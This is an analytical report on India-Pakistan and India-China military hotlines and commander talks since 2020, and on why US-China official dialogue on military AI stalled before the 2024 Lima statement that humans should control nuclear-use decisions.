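A hotline also helps only if officials choose to use it. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The hotline was working and the border was calm, but India did not use the line to warn Pakistan and publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later.

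### The call of 10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Firing along the Line of Control resumed within days, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir with missiles, artillery and drones. Four days of fighting followed. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) estimates that fewer than 200 people died in all.

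Other channels did not help much at the start. Pakistan had appointed its intelligence chief as national security adviser just before the fighting to revive a dormant link to Doval. Its foreign minister then said the two advisers were in contact, but the Pakistani army said they had not spoken directly. The hotline, however, stayed in use. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries, found that this was a change from some earlier crises, when each side had suspected the other of using the line to deceive it.

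The main events of the last day are reasonably clear. In the early hours of 10 May, India struck the Nur Khan airbase, next to Pakistan's military headquarters, and about ten other sites. At four in the morning in Islamabad, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, telephoned General Asim Munir, the Pakistani army chief. *How a fragile truce over Kashmir was hastily brokered* (Ellis-Petersen, 2025) describes the call as the start of eight hours of American mediation. Rubio spoke to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, later that morning. At 3.35 in the afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's DGMO called his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, and they agreed to stop all firing and military action at five.

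The three governments give different accounts of how the ceasefire came about. Donald Trump announced it before India or Pakistan did, crediting "a long night of talks mediated by the United States" in a post that the Stimson Center (2025) reproduces. He later said that he had used the prospect of trade deals to get it. India says that the two armies agreed to it between themselves, at Pakistan's request. Pakistan thanked Washington and denied having asked for anything. Its army spokesman said that India had requested a ceasefire on 7 May, after the first strikes, and that Pakistan had refused to answer until it had retaliated. Ghai has also described an approach on 7 May, but he says that he was trying to explain to his Pakistani counterpart why India had struck, and that Pakistan brusquely turned him away. He and the Pakistani spokesman may be describing the same contact.

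Retired officers still disagree about why Pakistan asked for a ceasefire. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, says India had further waves of strikes ready and made Pakistan wait, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). He also says Pakistan asked because it thought its own strikes had worked. This is hard to reconcile with the popular Indian belief that the damage at Nur Khan forced Pakistan to give in. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in a Reuters interview carried by BusinessWorld that the attack on the base left Pakistan "with no option but to retaliate". Clary's chronology fits Chauhan's version better, since Munir appears to have agreed to seek a ceasefire before anyone could have finished assessing the damage on either side.

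Hindustan Times' *'It didn't leak from us'* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Chauhan also hinted that Pakistan had leaked the ceasefire to the Americans. A leak would explain how Trump could announce a deal he had not made, but not why Rubio was phoning both sides that morning.

The accounts of how the ceasefire was reached conflict less than the governments' positions do. Rubio probably got Munir's consent and passed it to Jaishankar. The Stimson Center paper cites an Indian journalist close to the government, who reported that Jaishankar then said any proposal must come through the established military lines. If so, India insisted on the hotline for a political reason. India has accepted American help in ending several crises, but since 1972 it has refused outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute, and a call between the DGMOs let it describe the ceasefire as bilateral. The two officers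 did settle the timing, but McClafferty's interviewees said that political leaders make the decision itself and the DGMOs then work out the details.

Military and political authority are hard to separate in Pakistan. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the army chief, Asim Munir, because Munir had the power to decide in practice. Their call did not fit the usual military or diplomatic channels, and it seems to have been the most important conversation.

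The Americans also tried to attach terms. Rubio offered Munir help in starting "constructive talks" and announced on 10 May that the two governments had agreed to discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India denied agreeing to any such talks. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) notes that the ceasefire broke down within hours but then held uneasily. The DGMOs spoke again on 12 May and agreed to consider reducing troops near the border. By the end of the month, Pakistan's most senior general told Reuters that both armies were nearly back in their positions from before the Pahalgam attack. Officers could arrange this much because it only restored the earlier deployments.

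A 1988 diplomatic agreement that binds the two governments not to attack each other's nuclear installations also survived the fighting. Some of McClafferty's interviewees believe that it held throughout and helped to keep the conflict below the nuclear threshold. However, the agreement covers declared facilities and does not cover an airbase close to the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. It is also hard to know how much difference the agreement made, because India already knew that striking a reactor would be dangerous.

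### Twenty-one rounds in Ladakh

Indian and Chinese generals were already talking before the deadly clash of June 2020. On 6 June, after weeks of scuffles in eastern Ladakh, Lieutenant General Harinder Singh of India's XIV Corps met Major General Liu Lin of the South Xinjiang Military District, and they agreed to move their troops apart. India says its soldiers went to check on 15 June that the Chinese had left a position in the Galwan valley and met resistance. China says the Indians crossed the Line of Actual Control and attacked first. Twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in the clash.

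At Galwan, both armies obeyed a 1996 agreement that forbids them to open fire near the line. The Stimson Center paper attributes most of the deaths to blows, falls on steep ground and cold. A ceasefire would have been useless in Ladakh because the two armies were not shooting at each other, so the generals had to discuss where each side's soldiers could stand and walk.

Indian commentators complained that China had sent a major general to meet a lieutenant general. This was partly a result of how the PLA organises its commands, as the officer in charge of that stretch of border held the lower rank. The difference in rank probably mattered little. Singh, the Indian general, could not negotiate freely either, because a group of senior officials in Delhi reviewed India's position between rounds. The same difference in rank exists on the hotline between India and Pakistan, yet two officers have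 used it to stop the firing across the border overnight.

India added Naveen Srivastava, the foreign ministry official responsible for East Asia, to its delegation for the sixth round of the generals' talks, on 21 September 2020. Two weeks earlier soldiers had fired warning shots, the first shots on that border since 1975, and on 10 September the two foreign ministers had agreed in Moscow that the troops should disengage. Srivastava also led the Indian side in the Working Mechanism for Consultation and Coordination (WMCC), a separate series of border talks run by diplomats, so he could carry proposals between the two sets of talks. The sixth round produced the first joint statement of the series, in which both sides promised to stop sending more troops to the front. His presence may have led to the statement, but the foreign ministers' agreement would explain it equally well. The next withdrawal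 came nearly five months later.

The commanders met 21 times between June 2020 and February 2024. Troops pulled back in five stages:

| Area | Withdrawal | Preceding contact |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan valley | July 2020 | Third round, then a call between Doval and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi |
| North and south banks of Pangong lake | February 2021 | Ninth round |
| Gogra | August 2021 | Twelfth round |
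| Hot Springs | September 2022 | Sixteenth round, two months before |
| Depsang and Demchok | October 2024 | Diplomatic and military talks, eight months after the last round |

In the first four withdrawals, both armies moved back and left a strip between them that neither would patrol. This made another clash like the one at Galwan less likely and let each government keep its claim. Indian soldiers and herders also lost access to ground they had used before 2020, which critics in India regarded as a Chinese gain.

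Depsang and Demchok were harder to settle. According to *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade* (Bhat, 2026), Chinese troops at Depsang were blocking Indian patrols from four of their long-standing patrolling points, numbered 10 to 13. India wanted to resume these patrols, so leaving a strip empty of troops would not have satisfied it. The generals met five more times after the withdrawal from Hot Springs, but these meetings produced no further withdrawals.

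### How the patrolling arrangement came about

Jaishankar met Wang Yi twice in July 2024, and the WMCC met at the end of July and the end of August. Doval met Wang in St Petersburg in September. On 21 October the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, the country's most senior career diplomat, announced that the two sides had agreed on patrolling arrangements along the line. He credited both diplomatic and military negotiators. A day later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in vaguer words that they had reached a solution. No general announced the agreement, and neither government has published its text.

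Narendra Modi and Xi Jinping met in Kazan, Russia, on 23 October. Reports disagree about whether the meeting or the agreement came first. Pasricha (2026), in *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*, writes that the meeting led to the agreement, but according to The Pioneer's *China reduced LAC troop deployment in 2025, Defence Ministry says* (2026), the face-off ended before the leaders met. Misri's announcement came two days before the meeting, and the troops finished withdrawing about a week after it. The wish to hold a meeting probably gave the negotiators a deadline, much as Nixon's visit to Moscow had for the 1972 naval talks.

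The diplomats had more to bargain with than the corps commanders, who could offer to move a tent if the other side moved one but had no authority over airline routes. India had made peace on the border a condition of normal relations. In 2020 it had restricted Chinese investment and banned many Chinese apps, and it also held off restoring direct flights. China wanted the restrictions lifted and the flights resumed.

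The 21 rounds still produced or prepared four withdrawals, and by 2024 the disagreement had narrowed to two places that both sides knew in great detail. Officers on the ground then carried out the October arrangement, checking that posts had been removed and telling each other about patrols in advance. But the later rounds show that a military channel can keep meeting for a long time without result once the remaining question lies outside its mandate.

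### Ordering a halt and settling terms

Once leaders want to stop the firing, two officers can arrange it by telephone in an afternoon. The order goes down an existing chain of command, and each side can hear within minutes whether the other has obeyed. Neither side gives up land or a legal claim, and each can start shooting again the next day if the other has not stopped.

No officer in Delhi, Islamabad or Beijing has a mandate to settle the terms of a withdrawal or a patrol limit, except where the officer also runs the country's policy, as Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, arguably does. An army that leaves a ridge may not get it back, so its government will want to know what it is getting in return, which may be something unrelated to territory. An agreed limit on how far patrols may go can also look like a concession about the border itself.

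The division of work between officers and diplomats depends on the mandate their governments give them and has little to do with who is a soldier. Generals drew the Line of Control in 1972, which was much like settling terms, but they did so because their governments had told them to. Commanders also cannot always order a halt by themselves. In May 2025 the two DGMOs had a working hotline for four days but could not end the fighting until someone above them had agreed.

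### Both borders in late 2026

The ceasefire with Pakistan largely holds, despite renewed shooting. In July 2026 Indian troops were in a firefight for about two hours in the Rajouri sector. Vesti, a Russian news site citing the Indian broadcaster NDTV, called it the first major violation since May 2025 and mentioned smaller exchanges before it. NDTV's sources said the soldiers had stopped "terrorists" from crossing, so it may not have been a fight between the two armies. IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026) reports that Indian soldiers fired at suspicious movement in Poonch district on 16 November, and mentions no Pakistani fire. Such incidents are far fewer than the 5,133 violations of 2020, but the two countries have not reached a settlement. Modi said in May 2025 that India had only paused its operation, and one of McClafferty's interviewees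 expects the next confrontation to begin at the level of violence where the last one stopped.

The October 2024 arrangement in Ladakh also appears to be holding. India's defence ministry reported in September 2026 that China had significantly reduced its deployment along the border during 2025, leaving ten brigade-sized forces near the line and ten in training areas further back. Pasricha notes that the ministry gave no figures for Indian troops and that both countries keep building roads and tunnels. Bhat estimates that China has cut its forces in eastern Ladakh by about half from their peak, and he thinks it did so mainly because supplying so many troops there was difficult. If he is right, the agreement made the reduction possible but was not the main reason for it. He also reports that critics complain India has normalised relations before regaining everything it had in early 2020.

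Tensions have moved east to Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) reports that residents had been seeing Chinese soldiers and graffiti since July 2026, and that a senior official of a paramilitary force publicly confirmed many face-offs in October. The two armies responded to the tensions by copying the Ladakh model. Senior commanders met on 6 and 7 September, one day on each side of the line, for the first talks at that level in the eastern sector. *India and China Corps Commanders held talks in Arunachal Pradesh, confirms MEA* (IANS, 2026) quotes the Indian foreign ministry as saying that the meeting followed understandings between Doval and Wang in August 2025 and August 2026, and then two WMCC meetings. The political envoys had thus created the military channel, and diplomats had prepared its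 agenda, before the commanders met.

A second round began on 8 November and lasted nearly ten days. Lieutenant General Girish Kalia of III Corps led the Indian side, and this time a foreign ministry official attended from an early stage. Bishnu J, in *India, China wrap up second round of military talks on Arunachal border*, lists the subjects as rules for encounters, open lines of communication and the prevention of incidents. He adds that it was unclear whether any measures would take effect before winter. Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* (2026) describes India's aims similarly. One of Bhattacharjya's unnamed sources said that de-escalation was already visible on the ground. Snow may be part of the reason, since it makes patrolling harder every year.

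Outlook India's *China Says India Border 'Generally Stable'* (2026) reports that China called the border "generally stable" that same week and repeated that it does not recognise Arunachal Pradesh as part of India. Kalia and his Chinese counterpart can agree on how two patrols should behave when they meet there. Doval and Wang handle the territorial dispute that brings both patrols to the same place, and in August, after 25 rounds of talks, they agreed to keep looking for a political settlement.

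## Why AI stayed off the US-China military agenda

American and Chinese officers did not get as far on AI as Indian and Chinese generals, who have kept meeting about territory that neither side's officers could concede. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reports that the Defense Department twice asked to discuss AI risks with the PLA, which kept the subject off the agenda both times. During the same years, experts and former officials from the two countries were discussing AI risks outside government.

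### Two requests

Allen disclosed the requests in the spring of 2022 in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. He wrote that the requests and refusals were unclassified but that the US government had never publicly acknowledged them. He did not give dates or name the meetings or the officials who asked. The requests must have come between 2018, when the Pentagon set up the centre, and the commentary's publication. The yearly policy talks are a likely place for them, because the U.S. Air Force describes those talks as partly a way to set the agenda for the year's other exchanges, but Allen's account does not confirm this.

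He worried that a Chinese early-warning system using AI could wrongly report an American attack, leading China to start a war while believing it was retaliating. In March 2021, a US national commission on AI had recommended that the Pentagon discuss the technology's effect on crisis stability with the Chinese military.

The evidence for the refusals is therefore one former official's word, though he was well placed to know and later reports fit his account. South China Morning Post's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust to agree rules* reports that Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun did not discuss military AI when they met in Singapore in mid-2024, a few weeks after the two governments' envoys held AI talks in Geneva. In May 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* still urged the two presidents to order their militaries to discuss the subject, and noted that China had raised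 AI as an area for cooperation when the presidents met in October 2025. Beijing was evidently more willing to talk about AI than to let its officers do so.

### Why the PLA may have refused

The PLA has not publicly explained why it refused to discuss AI, so every explanation is an inference. Protest against American policy is the explanation that fits the dates worst. The refusals came before China suspended military talks in August 2022 and before Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports that October. Beijing had older grievances, but the PLA was still attending other meetings with the Pentagon, so it was refusing to discuss AI, not refusing all contact. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Chinese diplomats, by contrast, later attended AI talks in Geneva and used them to protest American "restrictions and pressure".

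Another possibility is that the PLA regarded AI as the foreign ministry's business. A senior PLA officer who spoke anonymously to the South China Morning Post in Singapore pointed to Beijing's work at the United Nations and its own proposals for global AI governance. A foreign ministry arms control official, Li Chijiang, led China's delegation to a 2026 summit on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But the ministry could hardly have stopped the PLA from discussing AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the armed forces. Within the ministry, the department for North America and Oceania ran the Geneva talks, rather than the arms control department.

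The arrangement probably suited the PLA, because Chinese diplomats could call for rules on military AI at the UN while officers did not have to answer questions about their own systems. Allen similarly argues in his CSIS commentary that Beijing had little to gain from a meeting, since China was already earning a good reputation by calling for dialogue and Washington was publishing a lot about its own safeguards.

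Chinese authors put more weight on distrust. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, describes a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. She writes in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China sees American export controls and investment screening as attempts to contain its AI development and preserve American dominance. Her reply does not mention the Pentagon's requests. The anonymous PLA officer in Singapore was blunter, accusing the United States of putting AI into weapons as quickly and extensively as possible.

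The American and Chinese accounts conflict less than they appear to. According to a 2024 commentary in The Diplomat, an American proposal to keep AI out of nuclear command never appealed to Beijing because China would have been making a new promise in return for one that Washington had already made. The United States had declared in 2022 that humans would take part in all critical decisions on using nuclear weapons, and had agreed with Britain and France to keep launches under human control. On military AI more generally, Americans thought that publishing their policies showed good faith, but it also left them with less to offer in exchange for Chinese commitments.

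Secrecy is the strongest explanation. Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024) reports that even after a year of better relations, the two militaries were not discussing risks in space, cyber or nuclear defence either. They were discussing ships, aircraft and telephone calls, where each side can already see much of what the other does. AI is harder to discuss without revealing something. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, points out in his reply to Sisson that an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite with AI software from one without it. Checking a promise about AI would therefore require access that might expose weaknesses or help spies. The PLA may also be hiding how little it has, since CNAS describes its ambitions for AI as "clear but untested".

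Still, a general discussion of accidents need not reveal any secrets, and the PLA could have sent someone just to listen. Party control helps explain why it did not. A commentary in The Diplomat (2025) says China's leaders would have to let officials engage openly "without fear of retribution", which implies that officials cannot do so now. An officer has little reason to ask for permission to discuss a new, sensitive subject with Americans. But on both occasions Beijing received the agenda request before the meeting and had time to approve it. Party control meant that the leadership had to decide, and it probably kept AI off the agenda to protect secrets and because it had nothing to gain. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, reports that Chinese analysts expected Xi and Trump to take up communication on military AI themselves, which fits this reading.

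Not all Chinese experts defend the refusal. In 2020 Zhou Bo, then a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times that the two countries would need rules on AI. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, proposes a regular but deliberately narrow channel on military AI. In an incident, officers would use it to establish whether a dangerous malfunction was real or faked and whether it was spreading. They would exchange a few details, such as the time, the affected sector and the steps taken to contain it, and leave blame for later. Sun Chenghao, in the volume from Tsinghua CISS, is more cautious, advising the governments to build on the principles they already share instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues". He sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI.

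### The talks outside government

The best-known unofficial dialogue on the subject began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a transcript of a public discussion among the dialogue's members, Xiao recalls that Brookings proposed the talks after a session on AI at a Beijing security forum in July 2019. Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation has funded them. The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, meeting in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video.

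Kahl has led the American team since about 2023. As under secretary, he was the Pentagon's top policy official, and few people outside government know better what an American negotiator would be allowed to say. The team also includes academics, war-game specialists and former White House staff. The Chinese side draws on more than 20 experts, not all of whom attend every meeting.

The dialogue started with written memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up, thought these mattered because a government that believes its rival is careless about safety has a reason to cut corners too. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons that disguised which country was which. Later the teams put Americans and Chinese on the same side of a game. They found that they could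 discuss even nuclear use this way, something their governments' officers were not managing to do.

The American and Chinese experts' most concrete product is a pair of glossaries. Brookings (2024) published the American one in August 2024 and added terms in 2025 and 2026, while the Chinese experts published their own. Neither team tried to impose a single text. In the American glossary, "meaningful human control" requires a tested weapon and trained operators who decide consciously, with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. Dong Ting, a Chinese member, said the two sides discussed that term to find out why they understood it differently. The definitions are not binding, and the American glossary states that official policy overrides them.

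The members have also made proposals. Kahl's list, in the exchange with Sisson, includes:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents;
- advance notice of exercises that use drone swarms or other autonomous systems, with an account of safety lessons afterwards;
- a pledge that a human must approve any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime;
- a promise not to fake each other's official communications with AI.

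The pledge on human approval comes closest to the 1972 naval rules, because it covers encounters that already happen every week. Sun replies, however, that in many systems that nominally keep a human in control, the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. A pledge would therefore need some way to show that the control was real. *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author and published by Brookings in September 2026, returned to acceptable uses of AI.

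The clearest evidence of retired officers taking part comes from what appears to be a separate series, whose members took up AI around 2018. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a round held in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Mark Beall, who held Allen's post at the centre before him, has also done unofficial work of this kind. *Ahead of Beijing*, which he wrote with Kelly, describes quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing on the risk of losing control of AI. Former officials of the centre have thus talked to Chinese experts about risks that the PLA would not discuss with the Pentagon.

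In one exercise in the series that Shanahan joined, an algorithm error causes one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The participants concluded that neither government would believe the other if it called the death an accident. They moved from general principles to testing standards and to how a country should investigate such an accident, since neither would let the other's investigators in. The talks were not always friendly. A former senior American official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting that 75 per cent safety would be enough, and asking whether the remaining 25 per cent would mean "One dead American?" The official thought the participant might have been joking.

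### Did officials use any of it?

The best-documented link between the experts and officials comes from the American team, which told DefenseScoop that it had met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before going to Thailand and would meet them again afterwards. Officials therefore knew what the experts were doing, but there is little evidence here of whether anyone changed a policy.

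One American participant in the unofficial dialogues, speaking anonymously, said that without them AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, but a participant has an interest in making the claim. Qi writes that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

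In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Brookings discussion two months later, Kahl said that the dialogue had found agreement on this aim and was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest made the boldest claim, tracing the result to the glossary. The American side cannot have needed persuading, since it had taken this position in 2022, but a White House official, Tarun Chhabra, said in June 2024 that China had rejected it at Geneva, according to The Washington Times (2024). China therefore changed its position in the five or six months before the statement, after more than four years of unofficial talks. The American glossary came out in that period, but diplomats were also at work, and CNAS attributes the pledge to "a year of grinding diplomacy". The unofficial talks may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but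 there is no public evidence that they changed the decision.

Evidence of the dialogue's influence is scarce, partly by design. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue and a former official, says such talks give governments "total deniability". An official who borrows an idea from them has good reason not to say so. Edelman claims only that the talks may give officials better ideas than they would otherwise have had.

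Proof that the expert talks influenced officials would have to come from someone other than the participants. The most convincing evidence would be a briefing paper, or testimony from a serving official who had not attended, showing that an idea from the talks had changed a delegation's instructions. A Chinese official text that used wording first worked out by the experts would also be strong evidence. Similar wording in an American text would be much weaker evidence, because the Brookings glossary takes many of its definitions, including the one for autonomous weapons, from Pentagon documents. Kahl's proposal for notice of drone swarm exercises would be a fairer test. If it appeared in an agreement between the two militaries, the experts could reasonably claim credit, unless officials had already been working on the same idea.

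## The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

The United States and China held official talks on AI despite the PLA's refusals, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping gave the subject to diplomats and White House staff. At Woodside in November 2023, the two presidents agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva, and produced no text. Six months later, in Lima, the presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

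### From Woodside to Geneva

Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists the AI talks as one of three main agreements reached at Woodside, along with the return of military talks and a deal on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Defence officials met again within two months, but the AI talks did not begin until six months after Woodside.

The presidents handled the nuclear question separately. Biden's aides had hoped to bar AI from the systems that command nuclear weapons, but the presidents set up no formal talks on this at Woodside, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Instead, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and most senior foreign policy official.

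An American official told reporters beforehand that the Geneva talks would not aim at "any particular deliverables", only at an exchange of views on technical risks, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The American delegation therefore apparently had no mandate to conclude anything. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing expected to gain insight and influence from such discussions and wanted to look like a responsible power.

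### The delegations of 14 May 2024

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tarun Chhabra, special assistant to the president and senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the foreign ministry |
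| Other participants | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department | Officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Defence bodies | None listed | None listed |

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and the Chinese summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino*, agree on which agencies took part. Neither lists the Pentagon, the Chinese defence ministry or the PLA. Because they do not name every participant, an officer on loan to the White House staff could have attended unnamed, but that officer would have been working for the White House, not the Pentagon. None of the three delegation heads was a minister or deputy minister.

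MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. This is probably a mistake, because both governments described the subject as AI risk in general and no defence agency took part, which would have been strange for a meeting on military AI.

### What each side raised

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The article does not give the four people's nationalities, but their account is the American side's complaint.

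Former American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegates meant what they said about loss of control. Sullivan thinks they did. He says the risk seemed remote to Beijing because it cared more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced systems. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that Chinese officials were so uninterested or unaware, since Chinese engineers follow American work closely. The answer matters for any later talks because evidence might change the delegates' position if it was sincere, but not if it was a bargaining tactic.

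The two governments published separate summaries the next day but no joint text. Keaten and Chan reported that the Americans complained of China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese complained of American restrictions. Each summary includes its own side's complaint and omits the other's. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino* takes "misuse" to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese summary also calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, whereas the American one mentions only "global consensus". Neither summary mentions human control of nuclear weapons, but the Americans evidently raised it, because Chhabra said a month later that China had rejected it at Geneva.

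Geneva therefore counts as contact, the lowest result on the scale. Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Neither summary lists any. In a report by Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, argues that even talks without results are useful because they show Washington where China is going with AI. By that standard Geneva was useful, since the Americans learned how little the two sides agreed on what the danger was.

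### Why no second round followed

Sullivan and Wang met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese press release in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange video calls between theatre commanders and a second round of AI talks. The first commanders' call took place within weeks, but the AI officials did not meet again under Biden.

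Neither government seems to have explained this. The American election was ten weeks away, which must have made preparation harder, but Biden had nearly five months left in office, and the two sides used part of that time to agree on the nuclear statement. Low Chinese interest is a better explanation. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang believed in the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. The first round had also left no list of tasks for a second. A call between two commanders needs less preparation, and the presidents had specifically asked for it at Woodside.

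During the transition, Sullivan urged Donald Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them not "particularly interested". The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years. The Geneva talks therefore failed the test set by Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, who had said that the real verdict would depend on whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*.

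### How the nuclear sentence came about

In 2022, two years before Lima, the United States committed to human control over nuclear weapons, a commitment Britain and France shared. Sullivan had also suggested a rule requiring all nuclear powers to keep "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons" (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American commitment (Asia Financial, *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*). In October 2024, a White House memorandum forbade using AI to get around existing nuclear launch procedures (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

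China resisted the idea for most of 2024, first turning it down at Geneva. In August, an American official complained that the Chinese were "nibbling around the margins of arms control" without following through (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). At a summit in Seoul in September, China declined to sign a non-binding text on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons.

Sullivan attributes the resistance to Chinese officials' distrust of American proposals to reduce risk and their reluctance to split visibly with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. He writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China had moved, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)).

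He did not say who did the drafting. The most likely route is his own channel to Wang, where the question had been left after Woodside. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. The talks may have helped by putting the request to a wider group of Chinese officials, but those officials refused it.

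In Sullivan's accounts, officers play no part in the negotiation. The two presidents hardly needed them, since each could speak for his nuclear forces, Biden as commander-in-chief and Xi as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

### What the two readouts say

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and again issued no joint text, but this time the two governments' accounts matched. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words and lists them among the "common understandings" reached. Officials must have settled the wording in advance.

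A second sentence deals with military AI in general, and the two versions differ slightly. The American readout calls for developing the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", while the Chinese one calls for a prudent and responsible attitude when developing it. Neither specifies what that would rule out.

The nuclear clause does not mention AI, but in both readouts it appears in a paragraph about AI. A short report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the connection explicit by saying that humans should have control "instead of AI".

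The clause covers only the decision to use the weapons. If software in an early-warning centre wrongly reported incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to act believed it and ordered a launch, the launch would be consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision. Gregory Allen was worried about this kind of accident when the Pentagon was trying to raise AI with the PLA. The Seoul text was broader, calling for "human control and involvement for all actions" of certain kinds concerning nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). China may have objected to that breadth, or it may have preferred to give its consent directly to Washington rather than as one of nearly a hundred countries.

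Some accounts overstate the Lima statement. The Los Angeles Times article describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, but neither government announced one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS considers a total ban unrealistic.

### What the Lima statement is worth

Lima produced a weak political commitment. The presidents "affirmed the need" for human control but did not say they would do or refrain from anything. The statement does not provide for inspections, and it is hard to see what an inspector would look at. Sullivan points out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles.

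MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments hardly bargained at all. In their view, each already wanted humans in control for its own reasons, neither made its policy depend on the other's, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Sullivan came close to conceding this in Lima, where he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, both governments can comply without changing anything.

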